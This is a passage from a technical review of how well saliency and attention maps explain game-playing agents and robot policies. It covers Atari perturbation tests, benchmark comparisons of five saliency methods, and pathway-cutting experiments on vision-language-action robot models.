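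Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency here and did not track where the agent sent the ball. Tosch and colleagues had tested the behaviour directly, in an agent trained with a different algorithm. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and counted the steps the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that builds tunnels should aim for the last brick wherever it is, or at least do about equally well on the left and the right. Instead, this agent sent the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like. It cleared one column near the centre very quickly, the column to its left and some bricks at the upper left a little more slowly, and took about equally long over all the rest.

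When Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, the agent coped with most of them, including angles it may never have seen in training, so it had not just memorized a sequence of moves. It had learned to return the ball, but showed no sign of choosing its target by looking for tunnels.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player moves along the passages of a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the on-screen score was often as salient as the player. Each game unfolds in the same way, so the agent could use the score to judge how far along its usual route it is. They tested the hypothesis that the agent does this to follow similar paths from game to game.

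They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs. Every change made the agent play worse to some degree, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score changed over time much as it did in the normal game. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency.

| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
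|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| New random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

The paper's text says only one of these four correlations is significant, but by its own numbers three are. The p-values deserve little weight, though, because they correspond to about 1,000 independent observations, and successive steps of a game are closely related. When an agent died, the researchers also carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, which may have produced some of the correlation. In any case, the correlations are weak, with the largest accounting for less than 8% of the variation.

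Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied very different results. This is a good reason not to use the brightness of a map to judge how well an agent will play, but it doesn't show that the maps were wrong. An agent that relies on the score should keep depending on those pixels when the number is false, and should play worse because of it, which is what happened.

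The maps therefore correctly indicated that the score mattered, but its role is less clear. The agent may have used the score to track its route, or an unfamiliar number may simply have disrupted the network. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by displaying the score from a later point in the same game and checking whether the agent makes the moves that belong to that point.

### Enemies near and far

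In saliency maps of Amidar, enemies looked brighter when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of one game and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, measured horizontally and vertically. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. If nearer enemies are brighter, the correlations should be negative. Asterisks mark p-values of 0.01 or less.

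| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, observed | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The text's claim that the observational data show no correlation between saliency and distance is too strong. For object saliency, enemy 4 has a small correlation in the expected direction and enemy 3 an even smaller one in the opposite direction. The figure of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint, because the p-value beside it is 0.35, which fits a correlation of about −0.03. With perturbation saliency, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer, so the impression that nearby enemies are brighter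 had some basis in those maps.

Moving the enemies made most of these correlations disappear. None of the five was significant for object saliency, and only enemy 1's was for perturbation saliency, which is weak evidence given five tests. Distance therefore seems to have little effect on saliency, and the correlations in ordinary play probably have another source, such as where on the board enemies and the player tend to meet. Atrey and colleagues say that observation alone was enough to reject the hypothesis in this case. But the perturbation maps are a better example of why intervening is useful, since observation alone would have supported the wrong conclusion.

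As with the tunnel, they measured saliency, not whether the agent avoided the enemies. Tosch and colleagues came closer to testing this with their own Amidar agent. The enemies had followed fixed loops in training, but the researchers made them move in other ways, including chasing the player on sight, and started them close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well until the researchers disabled the jump that lets the player pass an enemy. It then died quickly whichever new way the enemies moved. Tosch and colleagues suggest that such agents may have memorized the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid them. The comparison with the fixed loops is uneven, though, because an enemy on a loop returns to its usual place at the next step, wherever the experimenter puts it.

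### False maps and false readings

When the tunnel moves and the saliency map doesn't follow it, either the map or the claim may be wrong. Suppose an agent's only rule about tunnels is to send the ball to the left end of the wall when bricks are missing there. A faithful map marks a gap on the left but not one on the right, because only the left gap affects the action. A viewer who sees the left gap marked and concludes that the agent aims at tunnels in general has misinterpreted a correct map.

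A false map can behave in the opposite way. A method that works like an edge detector outlines the gap wherever it is, so its maps would follow the tunnel and seem to confirm the claim, even for an agent that ignores the wall. To separate the possibilities, the experimenter has to move the tunnel and watch both the map and the agent's aim:

| | Aim follows the tunnel | Aim does not follow the tunnel |
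|---|---|---|
| Map follows the tunnel | The claim survives the test | The map is false, since it marks something that doesn't affect the aim |
| Map does not follow the tunnel | The map is false, since it misses something that affects the aim | The claim is false, but the map may be true |

Atrey and colleagues' result belongs in the bottom row. If their map was faithful, the result refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are; otherwise, the claim loses the evidence it was based on. Tosch and colleagues observed behaviour that favours the bottom right cell, but in a different agent. Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to robots.

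The two faults need different remedies. A false map needs a better saliency method, but if the map is true and people misread it, a better method will give them the same map. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) offers a general account of this second problem. It separates the causal process that an explanation describes from the intentions that people read into it. An explanation can describe the process accurately and still mislead people if it leads them to read the wrong intentions into it. The paper proposes that explanations should have "aligned faithfulness", meaning that the process also behaves as people who see the explanation would expect.

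Their main example is a text classifier in two parts. One part selects words and the other classifies the text from those words alone, so the highlighted words are the only input to the decision. But the selecting part could classify the text itself and signal the class in code, for instance by highlighting words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. A reader would still assume that the meaning of the words mattered. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict the decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On a set of news articles with four classes, it was right up to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the models used such a code, but nothing in their design prevented it.

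Saliency maps of agents require at least as much interpretation. The viewer supplies the descriptions "aiming", "tunneling" and "celebrating", which may be wrong even if every highlighted region does influence the agent's decisions.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are best used as an exploratory tool, for forming hypotheses that other evidence can test. Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man is a good example. Their agents played poorly, and from the maps it seemed that they were not tracking the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agents received zero, rather than a penalty, for being caught. They could confirm this in the game itself, whether or not the maps were faithful. Saulières, whose survey lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents, still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of the method.

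### Testing the behaviour without a map

The Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle have plausible saliency maps, which mark the ball and both paddles. Changing the game revealed how much the agents depend on the opponent's paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues hid it but left the opponent in play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

To rule out the possibility that Pong is simply harder without a visible opponent, the researchers trained agents on a list of objects instead of an image, and left the opponent's paddle off the list. These agents played well in both versions of the game.

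The original maps may still have been accurate. They marked the opponent's paddle, among other things, and the agents did need it. The experiment shows that that paddle was necessary, but it doesn't rule out that the ball also had an effect. The viewers mistakenly assumed that an agent sensitive to all three objects must combine them as a person would.

Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to more than 30 Atari games. Because the original source code isn't public, they overwrote values in each game's memory while it ran. A fall in score could mean only that the changed game is harder, so they focused on changes that should make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

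About 130 people tested the difficulty of the changed games. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a changed version. People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. The agents' scores fell on most of the changed games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Colour changes hardly affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance.

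Blüml and colleagues take these results as evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts. The human scores make it unlikely that the new versions are harder, but not every failure has to come from a shortcut. An agent that does badly when the cars stop may have learned to time its moves by the traffic, or the network may respond unpredictably to a scene that was absent from its training. Pong allows a more specific conclusion because the researchers suspected a particular cue and could hide it.

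## Five saliency methods compared on four Atari games

Changing the game tests one claim at a time, and a person first has to come up with the claim by studying the maps. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) instead compared five saliency methods using measurements that a computer can repeat over thousands of screens. They knew of no earlier comparison of this kind for game-playing agents.

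The comparison used four deep Q-network (DQN) agents, one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and 1,000 states from each game. For each available action, a DQN computes a q-value, which is a forecast of the total reward if the agent takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. A trained agent normally takes the action with the highest q-value. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents play very well, and the other two play badly.

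### Five ways to score a region

All five are perturbation methods, which need only the agent's inputs and outputs. In the formulas below, I is the original screen, I′ is the screen with one region changed, q(I, a) is the q-value of action a, and c is the action the agent chose.

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers a small square with a single colour and scores it by how far the chosen action's q-value falls: q(I, c) − q(I′, c).
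- Noise Sensitivity, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes over all actions: ½ Σₐ [q(I, a) − q(I′, a)]².
- RISE hides many random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by roughly the average q-value of the chosen action when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the q-value from which patches are visible. The model's weights are the scores.
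- SARFA changes a region and scores how much this weakens the agent's preference for the chosen action over the others.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA. In one example, the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes Stockfish's evaluation of every move, so the earlier methods mark it as important.

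To avoid this, SARFA first turns the q-values into probabilities, P(I, a) = exp q(I, a) / Σ_b exp q(I, b). It then computes the drop in the chosen action's probability, Δp = P(I, c) − P(I′, c). If all the q-values change by the same amount, Δp is zero. A second term, K = 1/(1 + D), is smaller if the change also affects how the other actions compare with one another. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the probabilities of the other actions before and after the change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low. An earlier version of the benchmark, Huber and colleagues (2021), gives K as the divergence itself, which would reverse its effect. Since both versions report the same results, this is probably a misprint.

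The second term is questionable. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect the forecast for the chosen one. Puri and colleagues want the pawn to score low because it is irrelevant to the chosen move. But if removing the pawn made the other move better than the chosen one, Stockfish would play it instead, so its decision would depend on the pawn.

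Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on people. They gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps of the solution. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with a SARFA map and 41% with a Noise Sensitivity map. A third method scores pieces much as Occlusion Sensitivity does. Puri and colleagues' table lists 25% solved with its maps, although they write that these maps were slightly better than none. SARFA's maps also agreed best with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Huber and colleagues point out that agreement with experts doesn't show that a map is faithful to the agent.

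### State value and action value

Suppose a softmax policy has logits of 2 and 1 for its two actions, so it chooses the first with 73% probability. Covering region A changes the logits to 5 and 4, and covering region B changes them to 1 and 2. The table applies three of the formulas to these logits.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits after covering | (5, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Probability of the first action | 73%, unchanged | Falls to 27% |
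| Noise Sensitivity | 9 | 1 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | −3 | 1 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.63 |

Covering region A does not change the agent's behaviour, while covering region B reverses its preference, yet Noise Sensitivity scores A nine times as high as B. SARFA scores region A zero because covering it leaves the chosen action's probability unchanged.

In a DQN, a shift like the one in region A has a meaning. One can write each q-value as

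Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the state s and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is than the alternatives. If Pac-Man has just reached a safe part of the maze, every q-value may rise together, although the best direction hasn't changed. Only the advantages determine which action is best, but the network outputs only the sums. A map of a q-value may therefore show why the agent expects a high score and not why it turned left. Greydanus and colleagues could make separate maps because their agents computed a value estimate as a separate output.

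Huber and colleagues estimate the advantage as the q-value minus the average q-value of all actions. If the two numbers in the example are q-values, covering region A raises the average from 1.5 to 4.5 and leaves the advantages at 0.5 and −0.5. With n actions, the Noise Sensitivity score is then equal to

(n/2)(ΔV)² + ½ Σₐ (ΔA(a))²,

where Δ marks the change caused by covering the region. The cross terms disappear because the advantages always add up to zero. For region A, the whole score of 9 comes from the first part, and for region B, the whole score of 1 comes from the second. The more actions a game has, the more weight the score gives to a change in the state's value.

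For policies with logits, comparing probabilities instead of logits would fix the problem by giving region A a score of zero. Greydanus and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used logits because the maps were sharper, so they based the choice on how the maps looked.

### Randomizing the agents

Huber and colleagues ran the cascading randomization test on all five methods, starting with the output layer. Most of the maps changed about as much as those of the best gradient and relevance methods had in tests on image classifiers. But the Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, which computes the q-values.

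To find the reason, the researchers made two modified versions. One covered the circles in black instead of blurring them, and its results were much the same. The other kept the blur but scored only the change for the chosen action, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, and its maps depended far more on the output layer. The weakness was therefore in the formula, and they attribute it to adding up the changes over all actions.

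The sum may have this effect because it averages out the details of the output weights. The output layer multiplies the last hidden layer's activity, h, by a weight matrix, W, so the score is ½‖W(h − h′)‖². If W is random and there are many actions, the score is roughly proportional to ‖h − h′‖², which doesn't involve W. The map then mostly shows how strongly each region disturbs the hidden layer. By contrast, the change in a single action's q-value depends on that action's weights and can be positive, negative or zero for the same disturbance.

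LIME also looked bad on the similarity measure that compares edges, but did well on the other two. The bad result was probably an artefact, since LIME divides a given screen into the same patches every time, and the borders between them remain even if the patches' scores change.

### Uncovering the screen

The second measurement tests whether the pixels a map marks are the ones that affect the agent's output. The experimenter hides the whole screen and then uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those the map scores highest. After each step, the agent computes its q-values for the partly visible screen. If the map is right, the output for the chosen action should rise early. Plotting this output against the number of uncovered pixels gives an insertion curve, and the area under it is the map's score. Huber and colleagues decided against the reverse procedure,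 hiding the most salient pixels first, because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

The researchers ran four variants of the test. They replaced the hidden pixels with either black, which is close to the background colour in most Atari games, or random noise. As the output, they measured either the q-value, divided by its value for the full screen, or the advantage. They used the q-value to represent the state's value, although it also includes the advantage.

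Perturbation methods have settings such as patch size and colour, which people often adjust until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose those that did best across the four variants, excluding any that took more than about three seconds per map. This limit ruled out some better settings, such as smaller circles for SARFA, which improved its results considerably but took 12 seconds per map.

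The table shows the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers tested LIME with three ways of dividing the screen, of which the table includes one, SLIC. They added the versions with grey squares and blurred circles after seeing the first results. The last row is for maps made of random numbers.

| Map | q-value, black | q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
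| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

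No method does well in every column. With black squares, Occlusion Sensitivity scores 3.08 on the q-value when black hides the screen, against 0.53 for a random map. When noise hides the screen, the same maps score 0.54 and the random maps 0.85. Changing the squares to grey reverses the result. Grey squares may work better with noise because the noise averages to a middle grey. SARFA's black circles also score highest on the advantage when black hides the screen and lowest when noise does. RISE comes closest to working in all four variants, but it scores far below the best method in each.

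When the researchers measured the advantage with noise, random maps beat every method in the original comparison in two games. In Frostbite, the random maps scored 0.40 and the best method 0.38. In Space Invaders, the scores were 0.89 and 0.87, with standard deviations of about 4. The random maps' lead is too small to mean anything, but the methods showed no advantage over chance. The grey and blurred versions did better than the random maps in both games, scoring 0.66 and 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.04 and 1.02 in Space Invaders.

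Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns, and LIME did best there overall. Scores also varied most on Breakout. When the researchers measured the advantage with noise, the standard deviations were between about 5 and 8, and no average was above 0.85.

Across the games, Occlusion Sensitivity generally did best on the q-value and SARFA on the advantage, as long as the patch colour suited the test. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the other methods frequently marked the score display, which is a good guide to the state's value, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. They argue that a player doesn't need to know the score to choose the right move. They are right about the game, but the agent may still use the score. The Amidar agent played worse when Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score, although the rules of that game give it no reason to.

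Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can answer the general question of which region mattered most for a decision. They can answer narrower questions. With black patches in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, SARFA shows which objects' presence affected the choice of action, because covering an object in black effectively deletes it. The researchers recommend choosing the question first, then the method and settings. A systematic search helps find settings that score well, but the score is less convincing if the map and the test both black out pixels, because they then measure almost the same thing.

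### What counts as removing a pixel

The agent never saw anything like a half-noise Pac-Man screen in training. Some agents gave strongly negative values to fully hidden screens, which is why some of the scores are below zero. Others sometimes gave a hidden screen a higher value than the real one. When Huber and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, such cases turned the curve upside down, and the standard deviation of the advantage scores rose from at most 1.42 to as much as 165.

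Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found similar problems with image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector. They removed the pixels each method ranked most relevant first and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. The gradient multiplied by the input ranked best when they replaced the pixels with the dataset's average colour, but a method called SHAP ranked best when they used random colours.

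They also removed the least relevant pixels first. If a map is good, the network's confidence should then stay high for as long as possible. This test nearly reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little that the network needs. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour also changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so the test doesn't remove all the information in those pixels.

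Even with a fixed procedure, the ranking of the methods varied from one photograph to the next. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed. It is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent than the others'. A method that ranks first on average may therefore do badly on the image an overseer wants explained. The study covers a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof only that such measurements can be unreliable.

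The problem persists in newer networks. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a transformer that detects lesions in breast MRI scans. They removed the most salient patches first and measured the area under the confidence curve, so lower scores are better. When they replaced the patches with black, random maps scored 0.355 and the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, and the researchers suspect that the network was reacting to the unnatural patches. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer, so that the rest of the network received no information from them, random maps scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336.

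Blocking patches in this way is more principled because it doesn't feed the network an artificial colour. But it depends on the transformer's design, so it can't be used on the convolutional DQNs in the Atari comparison.

In the MRI study, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 when its maps were for one particular diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues combined the maps for all the diagnoses, which is similar to adding up changes over all actions, the score rose to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random maps. Their network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may differ in stronger models.

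All these measurements are proxies for faithfulness. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* avoids the need for proxies by testing explanations on an emulator whose mechanism is fully known.

### Saliency as a record of training

In *Attention Trajectories* (November 2025), Beylier and colleagues use saliency maps to compare groups of agents instead of explaining single moves. They add up the saliency on each object and divide it by the total for all objects to get that object's share. They repeat this measurement on the same set of about 50 inputs throughout training. They call these shares "attention", although they calculate them with relevance propagation, not from a transformer's attention weights.

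Because the inputs are the same at every stage of training, an edge detector would give the same shares each time, and any change in the shares must come from the network's weights.

The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. Early in training, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle in all of the agents. It later returned to the bricks in agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, where the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency. In agents trained with the other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, the bricks' share was about 20%.

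The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents sometimes lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any agent. The maps had therefore correctly indicated which groups of agents depended on the bricks' appearance.

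A further experiment traced part of this dependence to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. The bricks' share of the saliency rose from about 25% to about 60% with larger buffers. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the experiment used only three agents for each buffer size.

For a second test, Beylier and colleagues built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version only the first ball earned rewards, and in another the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Training agents with the balls' colours swapped didn't change which ball the maps highlighted more.

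These experiments validate the maps better than an insertion curve could, because they measure what the agents do in a working game. But they support comparisons between groups better than they support the exact shares. Doubling the size of the ball made its share much larger even at the start of training, before the agent had learned anything, so a figure of 60% for the bricks partly reflects how much of the screen they cover. The shares also don't separate state value from action value, because Beylier and colleagues compute them through the last hidden layer, which in A2C and PPO feeds both the policy and the value estimate. Only the recolouring established that the bricks affected the agents' moves.

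Their reason for preferring relevance propagation is weaker. In the two-ball Pong experiments, the other three methods they tried put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, and they take relevance propagation's cleaner maps as support for their choice. But a clean map isn't necessarily faithful, and for the Atari and Pong agents they used a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that such rules make maps insensitive to the later layers of deep classifiers, although the effect may be smaller in these agents, which have only three convolutional layers. The other methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks, which is more reassuring.

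The evidence is weaker in their third case, a simulated human arm that learns to press buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons had less saliency on the buttons than agents trained with moving ones. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the first group had learned to rely on sensing the arm's position instead of looking. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was inconclusive. The agents trained with moving buttons also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the difference in saliency could also reflect skill. A more direct test would be to move the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones and see where its hand goes.

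## A robot policy that attends to one place and reaches for another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on six robot policies in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They moved the objects the policies had learned to pick up and recorded where the gripper went. All six are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which receive camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers usually build a VLA by training a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, on recorded demonstrations of robot tasks.

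Most VLAs are transformers, networks that divide their input into tokens, such as a patch of the image or a word (or part of a word) of the instruction. The robot's movements are also represented by tokens, called action tokens. In every layer, each token is updated using a weighted average of the contents of other tokens. An attention map displays these weights over the image, for example the weight each patch has in the action tokens' averages. The network computes the weights anyway, so making the map takes almost no extra computation.

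Researchers often present such maps as evidence of what a policy relies on. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that a robot policy's attention maps are brightest over the objects and the points where the gripper touches them, and concludes that this provides "high interpretability" and explains why the policy copes well with new scenes.

Language-processing researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that such alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. *The elephant in the interpretability room*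 (2020) argued that people who want to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, which are designed for that. But the Atari comparisons show that those methods need testing too.

### Moving the object or changing the request

Zhang and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm. A typical instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket. In the demonstrations for each task, the requested object stands at a fixed position, its training place. A policy can therefore succeed either by locating the object in the image or by always going to the same spot.

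To tell these apart, the researchers recorded where the gripper first closed, because task failure alone doesn't show where the arm went. They call it a reach when the gripper first closes on the requested object.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. In 796 of 800 episodes, five of the models closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training, and they never closed it on the object itself. The sixth model, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes and went to its training position in 121.

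The arm might return to the training place because of the scene or because of the instruction. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which they kept a familiar scene but requested a different object in it, one whose training place was somewhere else. The arm could go to where it goes in that scene's usual task, to the requested object's training place, or to the requested object itself.

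| Model | Episodes | Place for the scene's usual task | New object's training place | New object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly follow what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut, in which the arm does what it usually does in that scene, whatever the instruction. The three π models mostly follow an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction changes where the arm goes, but the arm goes to a familiar place instead of to the object in the image. Both shortcuts can occur in the same model, as in SmolVLA and π0.5.

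### Attention from the object's name

The researchers then measured how strongly the words that name an object attend to its patches in the main camera's image. They divided this by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means no preference. For nine objects they had moved, the average value was 6.4 in π0.5 and between 0.8 and 1.5 in the four other models they measured.

They also ran a control in which the instruction named a different object in the scene. π0.5's attention to the same patches was then only 1.3 times the image average, so the high value wasn't just due to the moved object being conspicuous. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%.

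PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π models started, can also follow a moved object. π0.5 kept this ability through its general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST lost it during theirs, before any of the three trained on LIBERO.

The map matched π0.5's behaviour even less in the second test. Attention from the new object's name was 4.5 times the average on that object and 2.3 times the average on whatever stood at its training place. But the arm reached the object in only 2 of 200 episodes, so predicting its destination from the brightest part of the map would nearly always have been wrong.

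This left two possibilities. The network might locate the object without using its location to choose a movement, or it might use the location but give more weight to something else.

### Cutting the two pathways

In π0.5, the image tokens and instruction tokens attend to each other, and the action tokens attend to both. The instruction can therefore influence the movement through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, the image tokens attend to the instruction tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens.

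The weight with which token i reads token j is

exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where sᵢⱼ is a score that the network computes for the pair. To cut a connection, Zhang and colleagues set its score to minus infinity. The weight becomes exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The grounding cut stops image tokens from reading the instruction, and the direct cut stops action tokens from reading it. Both apply in every layer and leave the images, the instruction and the learned weights unchanged.

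If the network doesn't use the object's location, the grounding cut should not change the number of reaches. If it does, the cut should reduce that number. If the direct pathway pulls the arm away from the object, cutting that pathway should increase the number.

The researchers also counted reaches more strictly. In two of the five tasks, the swap had put the requested object in the training place for other tasks, so a reach there might come from a shortcut. The stricter count leaves out reaches in those two tasks but keeps their episodes in the total, so it can't exceed 120 of the 200. The table gives both counts. Without any cut, the looser count is 43 instead of 42 because the researchers reran the episodes.

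| Pathway cut | Reaches, stricter count | Reaches, looser count | First closes at the training place | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 43 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 6 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 104 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the grounding pathway eliminated all 29 reaches, so that pathway was already guiding the arm. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the reaches, so it had been counteracting the grounding pathway. With both cut there were only 4 reaches, so the extra reaches also depended on grounding. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave similar results: 35 reaches with no cut, 0 with the grounding pathway cut and 71 with the direct pathway cut.

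A map of the action tokens' attention, like those in *WorldGuide*, would not have shown the second effect. After the direct cut, the arm reached the moved object more than twice as often, but the action tokens' attention to the object barely changed, at 1.04 times its earlier value in the median episode. The grounding cut lowered that attention to 0.54 times its earlier value.

General disruption from cutting connections is unlikely to explain these results. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes under the direct cut, against 200 without it, and completed 196 tasks either way. Under the grounding cut, it still reached the requested object in 213 of 250 episodes. Either pathway is usually enough in a familiar scene, because both lead to the same place. Ordinary tests therefore don't reveal the shortcut, and the training demonstrations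 do little to correct it.

In a further experiment on the direct pathway, Zhang and colleagues gave the image tokens one instruction and the action tokens another. In the orange juice task, the image tokens received the correct instruction. When the action tokens received an instruction for a second object, the gripper closed at that object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, but it never did so when they received the correct instruction or none. In the alphabet soup task, giving the action tokens an instruction for another object raised the number of reaches from 21 to 41 of 50. These are only two tasks, but they show that an instruction carried by the direct pathway can draw the arm to a particular place, which the cuts alone could not show.

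With both pathways cut, the network produced movements without access to the instruction's content, yet the gripper still closed at the training place in 86 episodes. Like the instruction, the scene must be able to draw the gripper there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the image may have this effect, and that the direct pathway is not purely linguistic either, since the instruction tokens already carry information from the image. They applied the cuts to only two models, both in simulation.

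### What the attention did and didn't reveal

π0.5's attention reflected the real influence of the object's position on the arm's movement, although another influence usually overrode it. The Breakout test would therefore be too harsh on π0.5. It would count a map as false if the map follows a moved object but the behaviour doesn't, because such a map seems to mark something that has no effect.

A bright patch on a map over the image doesn't mean the arm will go there. The map can't show the competing influence, because that influence runs from the instruction tokens to the action tokens. To find it, someone has to move the object and then cut the connections to learn which influence is responsible.

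Attention still helped distinguish models that fail in the same way. π0 also returns to the training place, but its name attention stays near the image average. Under the direct cut, its gripper closed at the training place in 198 of 200 episodes and never on the moved object. Removing the shortcut doesn't help if the network has no usable information about where the named object is.

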